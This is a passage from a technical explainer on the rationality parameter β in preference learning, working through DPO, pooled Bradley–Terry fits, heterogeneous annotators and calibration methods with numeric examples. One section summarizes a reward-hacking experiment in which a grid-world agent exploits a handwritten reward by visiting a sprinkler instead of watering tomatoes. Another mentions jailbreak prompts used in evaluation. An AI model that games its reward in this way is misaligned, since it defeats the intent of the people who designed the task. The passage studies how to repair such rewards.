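h = ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − ln[π(l)/π₀(l)],

which measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the winner. Under the best policy, the utility gap between the two responses is λh, because the terms with Z cancel. A Boltzmann-rational teacher therefore chooses the winner with probability

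P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βλh)).

DPO trains the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, with a single coefficient c in place of the product βλ. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, equivalently writes the coefficient as λ divided by the annotators' noise scale, and notes that the noise scale is conventionally set to 1.

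In the example with a gap of 1, a teacher with β = 2 chooses the better response with log-odds of 2. If the developer sets c to 0.5, believing that it equals λ, training raises h until 0.5h = 2. At h = 4, the policy gives the better response 98.2% of the time, as in the two-stage method. The correct coefficient, 2 × 0.5 = 1, would have given h = 2 and a rate of 88.1%. Tuning c therefore compensates for a wrong β just as tuning λ does.

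This result assumes that training reaches the optimum. Changing c also changes how quickly the model learns, because the gradient of the loss with respect to h has size c/(1 + exp(ch)), which is c/2 at the start. Kruzhilov trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset with coefficients from 0.0005 to 0.01, all at the same learning rate. The policies with very small coefficients barely moved, although in theory the smallest coefficient should have moved the policy furthest. The KL divergence per token peaked at 0.83 with a coefficient of 0.002 and was 0.54 at 0.01.

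Kruzhilov explains this with a simple stopping rule. Suppose training on a pair effectively ends when the gradient falls below a tolerance τ. Solving for h gives

h = (1/c) ln(c/τ − 1),

provided that c is greater than 2τ. Below that value, training never gets started. The shift h is largest when c is about 4.6τ, and it then falls as c increases. The formula matches the shape of the experimental results, although Kruzhilov chose τ to fit those same results.

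A developer who tunes c may therefore also have to retune the learning rate. Common adaptive optimizers hide part of this problem, and Kruzhilov proposes a loss that has the same optimum but removes the direct effect of c on step size. The usual loss is also a poor guide for comparing coefficients, because it depends on c and h only through their product. In Kruzhilov's experiments, some runs had nearly identical loss curves even though their KL divergences differed several-fold.

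### Adding two rewards

No choice of λ can correct the scale when a developer combines rewards learned from teachers with different β values. Suppose one group of teachers compares responses for helpfulness and another compares them for harmlessness. The developer trains a reward model on each group's choices, assuming β is 1 for both, and adds the two rewards. The true β is 0.5 for the helpfulness teachers and 2 for the harmlessness teachers.

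| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response X, true utilities | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Response Y, true utilities | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Response X, learned rewards | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Response Y, learned rewards | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

X is the better response, but Y has the higher learned reward. If the starting model gives both equally often and λ = 0.5, the trained policy should choose X 88.1% of the time but chooses it 11.9% of the time. Raising λ moves X's share towards 50% and lowering λ moves it towards zero, but no value of λ makes X more likely than Y.

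The error comes from the ratio between the two β values. X leads by 2 in helpfulness and Y leads by 1 in harmlessness. X therefore has the higher learned sum only if the helpfulness teachers' β is more than half the harmlessness teachers' β, and here it is a quarter. If both groups had a β of 2, the developer would learn sums of 6 for X and 4 for Y, which are wrong by the same factor and still favor X.

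The developer could correct the error by multiplying the harmlessness reward by 0.25, which gives sums of 1.5 for X and 1 for Y. But the developer can't learn from the two datasets that 0.25 is the right weight. One group of teachers compared responses only for helpfulness and the other only for harmlessness, so no teacher traded one off against the other. A developer who picks the weight by reading responses is using their own judgment about that trade-off.

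Normalizing rewards separately before adding them doesn't reliably help. Christiano and colleagues fitted an ensemble of reward models, each to a different random sample of the same comparisons, then normalized each model's rewards and averaged them. This is reasonable when all the models estimate the same quantity, because it stops a model with unusually large outputs from dominating the average.

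Helpfulness and harmlessness may vary by different amounts. Suppose their true standard deviations across a set of responses are 2 and 0.5. Dividing by these numbers turns X's helpfulness of 3 into 1.5 and Y's harmlessness of 1 into 2, which produces the same wrong sums as in the table, apart from a constant. Normalization removes the effect of the teachers' β values but introduces the assumption that a typical difference in helpfulness matters as much as a typical difference in harmlessness.

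### Costs in money and time

A similar problem arises when a system weighs a learned reward against a cost that already has a unit. Suppose utility is measured in dollars, and an assistant can spend extra time checking an answer. Checking makes the answer worth $3 more to the user and costs $2 in time and computing, so it is worthwhile. If the teachers' β is 0.5 per dollar and the developer sets it to 1, the improvement appears to be worth only $1.50, and the assistant doesn't check. If the true β is 2 and the developer still sets it to 1, an improvement worth $1.20 appears to be worth $2.40, and the assistant spends $2 on it.

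In general, the assistant checks whenever β times the true gain exceeds the cost. It checks too rarely if its teachers were inconsistent and too often if they were very consistent. Changing λ doesn't help, because dividing the net benefit by a positive number can't change its sign. Freedman and colleagues' recommendation system would make the same mistake when deciding whether a professor's answer was worth the fee.

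The developer could instead adjust the weight on the penalty for checking until the assistant checks its answers about as often as it should. That requires another way to tell when checking is worthwhile, which the learned reward was supposed to determine.

### Wrong units and noisy labels

A lower β shrinks the learned utility gaps. This is a change of unit, and it persists however much data the developer collects. A lower β also adds random error, which can put items in the wrong order but decreases with more comparisons.

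Compensating for the unit can make the random error worse. With a true utility gap of 1 and 100 comparisons, a teacher with β = 1 gives an estimated gap of about 1 (standard error 0.23), and a teacher with β = 0.5 gives about 0.5 (standard error 0.21). To get the same average policy from both, the developer uses λ = 0.5 with the more consistent teacher and λ = 0.25 with the other. Dividing by the smaller λ also magnifies the error. If the estimate is one standard error too low or too high, the policy gives the better response 82% or 92% of the time with the more consistent teacher, and 76% or 94% with the less consistent one.

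Both effects may be at work in an experiment from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025). The experiment starts with a handwritten reward function that an agent can exploit. In one simulated task, the agent should water tomatoes in a small grid world, but the function also rewards it for visiting a sprinkler that only makes the tomatoes look watered.

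Their method trains a policy on the current reward and has a simulated teacher compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy. It then learns a correction, adds it to the handwritten reward and repeats the process. Each round in the grid world uses 361 comparisons. When the handwritten reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method penalizes corrections to the trajectories in that pair, on the assumption that their rewards need no repair.

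The teacher was Boltzmann-rational with temperature T = 1/β, and the learner assumed T = 1. Making the teacher noisier by raising T to 1.1 didn't affect performance, but raising T to 2 made performance worse. For a pair that the teacher gets right 90% of the time at T = 1, the rate falls to 88% at T = 1.1 and 75% at T = 2.

Noisier labels explain at least part of the decline. A majority vote of five answers about such a pair would be wrong less than 1% of the time at T = 1 and about 10% at T = 2.

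The wrong unit may also have contributed, because this method adds a learned reward to a fixed one. Suppose watering a tomato is worth 1 and the handwritten reward correctly gives 1. At T = 2, the teacher's choices fit best if the total reward for a tomato is 0.5. Fitting those choices pulls the total down towards 0.5, even though the handwritten reward was already right, while the penalty on corrections pulls it back towards 1. The result may mix rewards in the teacher's unit with rewards in the handwritten one, as when the developer added helpfulness to harmlessness. A method that learned the whole reward function from comparisons would halve every reward, which would leave the best policy unchanged.

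Repeating the experiment at T = 2 with a learner that knows the temperature would separate the two explanations. The learner would divide each predicted difference in return by 2 before calculating the choice probability, which corrects the unit but leaves the labels just as noisy. Any improvement over the original result would show how much the wrong unit had hurt performance.

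## What goes wrong when teachers or questions differ in noise?

A learner that assumes the wrong β for a whole dataset gets every utility gap wrong by the same factor, which is only a change of unit. If β varies within the dataset, different comparisons measure utility in different units, and no single factor can convert them all. Most developers still use a pooled fit, which fits one set of utilities to all the comparisons as if every teacher had the same β. Freedman and colleagues warn that unrecognized differences in teachers' rationality can significantly distort the learned rewards. The distortion changes the ratios between utility gaps and can even reverse the order of the items.

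### Two professors with the same values

Suppose Theory papers (T) are worth 0, Benchmark papers (B) are worth 1 and Application papers (A) are worth 3. Two professors agree on these values, but one has a β of 0.5 and the other a β of 4. Each answers half of the questions about every pair.

| Pair | True gap | Professor with β = 0.5 | Professor with β = 4 | Pooled choice rate | Log-odds of the pooled rate |
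|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over T | 1 | 62.2% | 98.2% | 80.2% | 1.40 |
| A over B | 2 | 73.1% | 99.97% | 86.5% | 1.86 |
| A over T | 3 | 81.8% | 99.999% | 90.9% | 2.30 |

Either professor's answers alone would give the right ratio of the A–B gap to the B–T gap. The log-odds are 1 and 0.5 for the first professor and 8 and 4 for the second, so the ratio is 2 in both cases. The pooled answers give a lower ratio because the more consistent professor is already right 98.2% of the time when the gap is 1. Doubling the gap barely raises that rate, so the pooled rate rises mainly because the other professor makes fewer mistakes.

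With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the pooled fit gives T a utility of 0, B 1.20 and A 2.80, so the gap between A and B is about 1.33 times the gap between B and T. A gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of T is truly worth 1.2, more than B's 1. The fitted utilities make the gamble worth 1.12 and B worth 1.20, so the learner wrongly prefers getting B for certain. It makes the same mistake whenever the chance of A is between 33% and 43%, and multiplying all the utilities by a constant doesn't fix this.

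Random answers are a special case of this problem. Christiano and colleagues' curve, in which 10% of answers are random, describes a pool where a teacher with β = 0 gives a tenth of the answers.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) state in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that no single Bradley–Terry teacher can represent certain mixtures of Bradley–Terry teachers. The two professors are such a mixture. A single Boltzmann-rational teacher with log-odds of 1.40 for B over T and 1.86 for A over B would have log-odds of 3.26 for A over T, and so would choose A 96.3% of the time, but the pooled rate is 90.9%. A developer who checked all three pairs could therefore detect a problem, but could not tell whether the cause was a mixture of β values, random answers or a different link function.

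### When the order reverses

The pooled fit at least put the three types of paper in the right order. Each professor chooses the better item more often as the gap grows, so their average choice rate rises too. As long as the same mixture of teachers answers every question, pooling amounts to assuming the wrong link function.

The mix of teachers often differs between questions. A developer might send medical questions to doctors and everything else to crowd workers. Suppose item A is 3 points better than a reference item, and a teacher with β = 0.2 compares the two. Item B is only 1 point better than the reference, and a teacher with β = 2 compares them.

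| | True lead over the reference | Teacher's β | Choice rate | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.2 | 64.6% | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 2 |

The pooled fit ranks B above A, although both teachers would rank A above B. It still matches the data perfectly, because nobody compared A with B and the comparisons form no closed loop to check. More answers of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in the wrong order.

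Comparing A and B directly may not be enough to correct the error. If the teacher with β = 0.2 compares them, A wins 59.9% of the time. But with equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, the pooled fit still ranks B above A, with scores of 1.20 and 1.14.

Chains of comparisons can reverse the order of two items even when every pair gets the same mixture of teachers, because pooling compresses one large gap much more than several small ones. Suppose the two professors, who answer equally often, compare an item worth 3 directly with a reference item worth 0. The pooled log-odds are 2.30. They also compare a series of items worth 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, each with the next. Every step of 0.5 has pooled log-odds of 0.95, so the item worth 1.5 gets a score of 2.86, higher than the 2.30 for the item worth 3.

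### Pooled learning as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what order a pooled fit produces in general. They consider any "hidden context", meaning information that affects the teacher's answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the teacher's identity, their mood or the instructions they received.

If the developer samples pairs uniformly at random, the learned utilities rank items by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by the average share of voters who prefer it to each of the others. In the example with the two professors, A's Borda count is 88.7%, the average of 86.5% and 90.9%. B's is 46.8% and T's is 14.4%.

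The proof follows from how a Bradley–Terry model fits data. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each item equals the number it actually had. Raising an item's utility raises its predicted wins against every opponent, so an item with more wins must have a higher utility. (The published theorem adds a small penalty on large utilities, which keeps the estimates finite and doesn't change the order.)

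Borda count gives the right order if all teachers share the same utilities and the same mix of teachers judges every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result for hidden context that raises or lowers items' utilities. The pooled order matches the order of average utilities if these shifts are independent, have the same distribution for every item and satisfy a mild condition on their spread.

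The result can fail if some items are noisier than others. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' simulations, items are numbers between 0 and 1. An item below 0.8 has a utility equal to its number. An item of 0.8 or more is worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss, so its average utility also equals its number. The item at 1 has the highest average utility, but it loses almost every comparison when the coin toss makes it worth nothing. Its Borda count is therefore only 0.55, the same as that of the item at 0.45. An item just below 0.8 has a Borda count of 0.9, so a system that maximized the pooled utilities would choose it over all the items with higher average utility.

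The researchers also used a real RLHF dataset, in which some raters judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on both kinds of judgments, without labels showing which question each rater had answered. They then compared it with models trained on only one kind, using pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for the one trained only on helpfulness data and 25.1% for the one trained on both.

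### Noise that depends on the question

One teacher can also have different β values for different questions. A programmer, for example, may judge code more reliably than poetry. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out in *The Expertise Problem* that an answer's reliability depends on both who gives it and how much that person knows about the relevant part of the task.

If every pair of items can have its own β, even unlimited data determine only which item in each pair is better, just as with a teacher who never makes mistakes. Whatever utility gap the learner assumes between the better item and the worse one, some β fits that pair's choice rate, and the choice of β for one pair doesn't affect any other. The learner can therefore assign any utilities that rank the better item in each pair higher.

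If β varies between prompts but is the same for all responses to one prompt, the learner can still recover the ratios between gaps within each prompt, but it can't compare gaps across prompts. With only two responses per prompt, each prompt has just one gap, so again the learner can recover only which response is better.

Researchers recover more by restricting how β can vary. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) sorts questions into categories and gives each teacher one β per category, but its method takes all these values as known. Siththaranjan and colleagues use another restriction in one version of their distributional preference learning. Their model gives each item a mean utility μ and a variance v, and item a beats item b with probability

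Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(vₐ + v_b)).

The term 1/√(vₐ + v_b) plays the role of β for that pair. The number of unknowns now grows linearly with the number of items, while the number of pairs grows quadratically. The variance may reflect careless judgments about an item or real disagreement about its value, and the model doesn't distinguish between them. A developer can still use the variance as a warning. The researchers trained a second version that estimates a distribution of utilities for each response. When they scored responses by the bottom 1% of that distribution, the pooled preference for harmful responses fell to 13.4%.

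### Estimating β from annotators' traits

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that all annotators share one reward function and that β depends on who they are. For an annotator with traits x₁, x₂ and so on, such as age group and education, their model for real data is

β(x) = x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + …

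The learner estimates each γ together with the rewards. The first trait has no γ because the researchers fix its coefficient at 1. This sets the unit, so the method can estimate how β differs between people but not its absolute size. Fixing the coefficient at 1 also assumes that the first trait raises β, because changing the unit cannot turn a zero or negative effect into 1.

The loss is convex in the rewards if β is fixed, and convex in the γs if the rewards are fixed, but not convex in both together, so the algorithm alternates between small steps in each. It provably converges to the true values if it starts close enough to them and several other conditions hold.

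They applied the method to 42,306 pairs of responses from the PRISM dataset, with scores from 1,500 annotators. They treated the higher-scored response in each pair as preferred. The table shows the estimated effect of some traits on β, compared with a baseline group.

| Trait | Effect on β | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35–44 | 0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
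| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they had used a language model directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

These intervals are probably too narrow because the analysis treats all the comparisons as independent, even though each annotator contributed 28 of them on average and a trait such as age varies only between people. The interpretation is also uncertain because the model assumes that everyone has the same values. If young annotators want different things from a chatbot, their choices will fit the shared reward function less well and they will appear less rational.

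The researchers then used their reward model to pick the best of many responses, and found that allowing for uncertainty in the rewards usually helped. But both methods in that test used the same learned rewards, so the comparison doesn't show whether letting β vary made the rewards more accurate.

### Lowering β for biased answers

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each recorded answer. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice. The learner then uses

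β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls.

D depends on which response the annotator chose. If a question invites a common fallacy but the annotator avoids it, the answer keeps a high β. This preserves useful answers to difficult questions, but β no longer describes a teacher. Suppose the correct response is 2 points better than the tempting one, and β is 0.9 if the annotator chooses the correct response and 0.1 if they choose the other. The formula then gives these choices probabilities of 85.8% and 45.0%, which add up to more than 100%, so in practice β serves as a weight on each answer.

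The weights can outvote a biased majority. Let d be the learned reward of the correct response minus that of the tempting one, and suppose three annotators choose the tempting response for every one who chooses the correct response. With weights β_c for correct choices and β_t for tempting ones, the log-likelihood is proportional to

ln σ(β_c d) + 3 ln σ(−β_t d).

Its slope at d = 0 is (β_c − 3β_t)/2, so the correct response gets the higher reward if β_c is more than three times β_t. With a fixed β, the majority's choice gets the higher reward whatever the value of β.

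Horter and her colleagues tested this on CogBias, a collection of about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. They simulated annotators by labelling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model and used it to train the language model Mistral 7B. The table shows how often the resulting model gave the correct answer.

| Training | Correct answers |
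|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Fixed β | about 1.7% |
| β adjusted for bias | 67.6% |

With five biased labels for every correct one, the adjusted method still scored 53.5%. On a much smaller set of only 21 questions, it scored 49.2%, while the fixed-β methods scored about 9% to 10%.

The judge supplies the information that the comparisons lack. The method improved accuracy by more than 80 percentage points on all 21 types of bias that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time. On the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy improved by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used correct answers to tune k and θ, and 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge on CogBias. These steps are possible for questions with a known answer. For a poem or a moral dilemma, a developer who lowers β for "biased" choices may be overruling the annotator's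 values, as Horter and colleagues acknowledge.

### When teachers have different values

Differences in noise are harder to deal with when teachers also want different things. A developer then has to combine the teachers' preferences, often by averaging their utilities. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, which annotators compare equally often.

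| Response | Utility for type 1 | Utility for type 2 | Average | Borda count at β = 1 | Borda count at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 53.6% | 52.0% |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 45.2% | 44.6% |

Y has the highest average utility, but the pooled fit ranks it first only in the second of two cases: when everyone's β is 1, X ranks first, and when everyone's β is 0.5, Y does. If the two types had the same values, halving everyone's β would change only the unit of utility. Here it also changes the ranking, because the two types' choice rates approach 0 and 100% at different speeds as β increases.

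The ranking can also depend on how often each option is sampled for comparison. With β = 1, raising Z's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% moves X ahead of Y. Shirali and his colleagues then estimated the utilities of different political groups from 1,519 questions in American opinion surveys. For 306 of the questions, changing the sampling frequencies could change the Borda order.

Without information about who gave each answer, even unlimited data can't reveal the average utilities in general, because a few people with strong preferences have little effect on a choice rate. For example, two populations, both with β = 1, could each choose X over Y 50.5% of the time. In one, 1% of people prefer X by 100 points and the rest are indifferent, so the average gap is 1 point in favor of X. In the other, 2% prefer X by 10 points, 1% prefer Y by 100 and the rest are indifferent, so the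 average gap is 0.8 points in favor of Y.

Such cases can't arise if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume in *The Sign Estimator*. For any pair of responses, someone whose utility gap is 5 points above average is then balanced by someone whose gap is 5 points below, so most people prefer whichever response has the higher average utility. (In this paper, β is the list of weights that a user gives to the features of a response, not the user's rationality, and every user has the same amount of noise.)

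The method therefore uses only which option the majority prefers in each comparison. It finds the utilities that agree with as many choices as possible, rather than those that maximize the likelihood of the choices. This recovers the order of the average utilities, but not their scale. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for most estimators. Finding the exact optimum is also computationally hard, so the method uses a smooth approximation.

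The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. Each was a language model prompted with a real person's survey answers, and together they judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot responses. The researchers fitted a list of weights to each simulated person's preferences and averaged these lists to get the target. The standard method's weights were about 63° from the target, and the sign estimator's were about 41° from it. The sign estimator also reduced the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from about 13% to less than 8%. These results are encouraging because the simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, but the test involved no new human judgments.

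Shirali and colleagues use additional labels instead of symmetry. One person of each type answers every question, and the learner keeps only the questions on which they all agree. If two teachers have log-odds g and h of choosing X over Y, the probability that both choose X divided by the probability that both choose Y is exp(g) × exp(h) = exp(g + h). So the log-odds of a unanimous answer are the sum of the individual log-odds, which gives the average utility when all the β values are 1.

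The same calculation removes the distortion from the pooled fit of the two professors. When they agree, the log-odds are 4.5 for B over T and 9 for A over B, so the ratio is 2 again. But they disagree on 38% of the questions about B and T, and the calculation discards those answers. Even among the unanimous answers about A and B, only one in about 8,100 favors B, so the learner would need very many of them to measure the gap between A and B.

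One test simulated three types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length responses. The pooled reward model agreed with the average utilities on 89.6% of test pairs, and training on unanimous answers raised this to 93.9%. The researchers also prove that, with more than three types, no method that trains the policy directly, as DPO does, can use the disagreements and still guarantee the right policy.

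### Is it noise or taste?

All of these methods for averaging utilities assume that every teacher has the same β. If β is unknown, a near-even choice rate may mean carelessness or indifference, and knowing who gave each answer doesn't show which.

Aouad and his colleagues imagine a population in which 70% of people slightly prefer X, with a gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer Y. If the minority's gap is 10, the average utility favors Y by 2.3 points, but people choose X 51.2% of the time and a pooled fit favors X. The researchers regard this as a serious error. If the minority's gap were instead only 1 and their β were 10, every choice rate would be the same, but the average utility would favor X by 0.4 points and the pooled fit would be right.

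If a developer learns each person's utilities separately, with β set to 1 for everyone, and then adds them up, more consistent people therefore get more weight. If two people care equally and their β values are 0.5 and 4, the second counts eight times as much as the first. A pooled fit also favors the second person, but less strongly. Aouad and colleagues show that if the differences between compared responses follow a bell curve, the fit is proportional to a weighted sum of everyone's preferences, with each person's weight equal to their average value of P(1 − P). When each person's utility gaps have a standard deviation of 1, someone with β = 4 has about 3.1 times as much influence as someone with β = 0.5.

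Their conclusion that the pooled fit ignores people whose choices have almost no randomness doesn't follow from their formula. As β grows, a person's weight falls in proportion to 1/β, but the preferences it multiplies grow in proportion to β, so the person's influence levels off. In this example, it never exceeds 3.4 times that of the person with β = 0.5.

Economists have faced the same problem in studies of consumer choice, where they call it separating scale from taste. *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (Swait and Louviere, 1993) proposes a test for comparing two groups of people. The analyst fits utilities to each group separately, then fits both groups together with shared utilities that are multiplied by a single constant for the second group. If the joint fit is almost as good as the separate fits, the groups differ only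 in scale.

The two professors would pass this test with a multiplier of 8. A third professor, with log-odds of 4 for both B over T and A over B, would fail it when paired with either of them, because the third professor's log-odds have a ratio of 1, theirs have a ratio of 2, and multiplying both log-odds by the same number doesn't change their ratio. The test can detect people who want different things, but it can't show whether a multiplier of 8 means that one professor is more careful or that the papers matter more to her.

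Later models allow both scale and taste to vary from person to person. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) developed one of the best known in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, which Liu, Lu and Sun cite as the source of their scale model. But Hess and Rose (2012) argued in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?* that such models don't separate the two. A change in scale multiplies all of a person's utility weights by the same number, which is just one way for the weights to vary together. A model with a separate scale parameter may therefore fit better only because it allows a more flexible distribution of tastes.

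The same objection applies to the estimates from PRISM. Annotators aged 55 to 64 may have read the responses more carefully than younger ones, cared more about the differences, or had tastes closer to the shared reward function. Any of these would raise their estimated β, but only more careful reading would be a good reason to trust their answers more.

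## What extra information can pin down the rationality parameter?

Comparisons determine only the product of β and the utility gap, so a learner needs other information to separate the two. It might know the size of one gap, or measure something that depends on β and the gap in a different way, such as how long the teacher takes to answer. The table lists the main options, each of which relies on its own convention or assumption.

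| Additional information | What it determines | What the learner still has to fix or assume |
|---|---|---|
| One pair with a known gap | β and every other gap | The unit of the known gap |
| Known payments attached to the options | β per dollar and every gap in dollars | That each extra dollar is worth the same |
| Several teachers with the same utilities | The ratios between their β values | The overall scale |
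| Answers about a reward function the learner already knows | β for those answers | That β stays the same for the unknown reward function |
| Choices between gambles | The ratios between gaps | The overall scale |
| Response times | The gap and the teacher's caution, separately | The amount of noise in the teacher's evidence |

### A known utility gap

Suppose the learner knows that the apple is 6 points better than the banana. The teacher picks the apple 95.3% of the time, which gives log-odds of 3. The rationality parameter β is therefore 3/6 = 0.5, and the learner can use it to convert this teacher's other choice rates into utility gaps.

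Freedman and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let i be the worse item, j the better one, and P the probability that the teacher picks the worse one. Their proof stretches the utility scale so that i is worth 0 and j is worth 1. To keep the choice probabilities the same, it multiplies β by the original gap, which gives a new parameter β′. On the new scale, P = 1/(1 + exp(β′)), so

β′ = ln(1/P − 1) and β = β′ / (U(j) − U(i)).

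If the gap is unknown, the learner can still calculate β′, which is the teacher's rationality in units where this particular gap equals 1.

An error in the anchor rescales every other estimated utility gap. If the apple's lead over the banana is assumed to be 5 points but is really 6, the learner estimates β as 0.6 instead of 0.5 and makes every other gap five-sixths of its true size. The learner also needs about 230 answers about the anchor pair to estimate β with a standard error of 10%, even with the most informative pair.

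A known utility range works in the same way if some item sits at each end of it. If the learner knows only that all utilities lie between 0 and 10, it can find only a lower bound on β. The apple's lead over the banana is then at most 10, so log-odds of 3 mean that β is at least 0.3.

### The units in the vaccine example

Freedman and colleagues used their theorem to set β for the three COVID-19 tests in their simulated vaccine trial. They interpreted a test's sensitivity, the share of infections it detects, as the probability that the test "prefers" an uninfected patient to an infected one. They used the gap between the highest and lowest utilities as the anchor.

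Calculating backwards from the published table shows that the units don't match. The listed utilities run from 8 for no symptoms to 0.5 for a fever, a gap of 7.5. The next table shows how accurate each test would be with the published β at gaps of 1 and 7.5. The last column gives the β that would produce the same accuracy at a gap of 7.5 as the published β does at a gap of 1.

| Test | Published β | Accuracy for a gap of 1 | Accuracy for a gap of 7.5 | Converted β |
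|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | 58.9% | 93.7% | 0.048 |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | 78.9% | 99.995% | 0.176 |
| PCR test | 2.54 | 92.7% | practically 100% | 0.339 |

Accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93% are plausible for these tests. But with a utility gap of 7.5, the antigen test would be wrong only once in about 20,000 comparisons, which no real antigen test achieves. The published β values therefore seem to assume a gap of 1, although the simulation uses them with utilities that span 7.5.

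The mismatch doesn't affect the ratios between the β values, but it does change which test is most informative. With the published values, the survey is the most informative about the size of the gap between no symptoms and a fever. With the converted values, the PCR test is nearly 14 times as informative as the survey about that gap, and it is also the most informative test for the other two pairs of symptoms.

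The paper also converts dollars into utility inconsistently. The text multiplies by 0.05, which would make a $42 antigen test cost 2.1, but the table lists 0.21, which corresponds to a factor of 0.005. Since the algorithm weighs the cost of a test against utility, this tenfold difference could change how often it runs one.

### Money as an anchor

Payments pin down the rationality parameter β when the teacher cares about the options personally. Suppose a teacher who will get to keep the chosen fruit picks the apple over the pear 62.2% of the time. The experimenter then adds $1 to the apple, and the rate rises to 73.1%. The log-odds of choosing the apple are β(Δ + m), where Δ is how many dollars more the apple is worth to the teacher than the pear, and m is the payment added to the apple. The $1 payment raises the log-odds from 0.5 to 1, so β is 0.5 per dollar and the apple is worth $1 more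 than the pear.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses the same idea in a system that pays participants so that honest answers are in their interest. Each participant's utility is their payment minus a private cost. The planner asks participants to choose between two allocations with different payments and estimates each person's β by maximum likelihood.

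The method assumes that utility rises in proportion to money. It also measures everyone's utility in dollars, though a dollar may matter much more to one person than to another. Payments are harder to use with RLHF annotators, who judge responses on behalf of other people. An annotator who earned an extra dollar for choosing response X might choose it just for the money, and that choice would not show how much better or worse they thought X was.

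### Teachers who share the same utilities

When teachers share the same utilities, we can infer the ratios between their β values even without an anchor. For example, the professors with β values of 0.5 and 4 had log-odds that differed by a factor of 8 on every pair.

Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, propose an algorithm that estimates the utilities and the ratios together, with no calibration data. The likelihood is the same as for a single teacher, except that each teacher has their own β. A learner can set one teacher's β to 1 to provide the unit. It can then alternate between improving the utilities and the other β values, as in Liu, Lu and Sun's method.

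Yamagata and colleagues also analyzed how assuming equal rationality affects the accuracy of the utilities. They tested their method on action advice, in which trainers give feedback as preferences between actions and an agent uses the learned utilities as rewards. In this test, their method performed better than learning with equal rationality.

The teachers don't all have to judge the same pairs, but their comparisons must overlap enough. Suppose the first professor compares Application with Benchmark papers and Benchmark with Theory papers, with log-odds of 1 and 0.5. These add up to 1.5 for Application over Theory. If the second professor compares only Application with Theory papers, with log-odds of 12, the ratio of their rationality parameters is again 8. If each professor had judged only one pair, and not the same one, any ratio would have fitted.

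If M Boltzmann-rational teachers each compare all pairs of n items, their choices provide M(n − 1) independent log-odds. The learner must estimate n − 1 utility gaps and M − 1 ratios between the teachers' rationality parameters, which leaves (M − 1)(n − 2) log-odds to check whether the teachers share the same utilities. Two teachers and three items provide one check, while ten teachers and ten items provide 72.

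The simplest version of this approach uses a single pair. Freedman and colleagues simulated it for 1,000 steps with two teachers whose β values were 0.01 and 1. They described the estimates as accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.061, but that error is large compared with the smaller β. They rescaled the larger estimate to 1, so all of the error comes from the smaller one, unless some runs put the teachers in the wrong order. The smaller estimate is then typically off by about 0.25, or 0.35 if the published figure is an average over both teachers, which is at least 25 times the true value of 0.01. The learner could usually tell which teacher was more reliable, but not that one was 100 times as rational as the other.

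*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) studies the same joint problem for crowd workers and lets β range from −1 to 1. The limit of 1 sets the unit only if some worker reaches it. Because β can be negative, the learner needs a further assumption to rule out a solution with every sign reversed, such as that most workers are trying to choose the better item.

### Calibration on a known reward function

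Another way to pin down the rationality parameter, β, is to tell people what to value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this in grid worlds where a robot's reward depends on the colors of the squares it crosses. They gave a person a known reward function, asked for feedback based on it, and chose the β that made the feedback most probable. They then used this β to infer reward functions that the learner didn't know.

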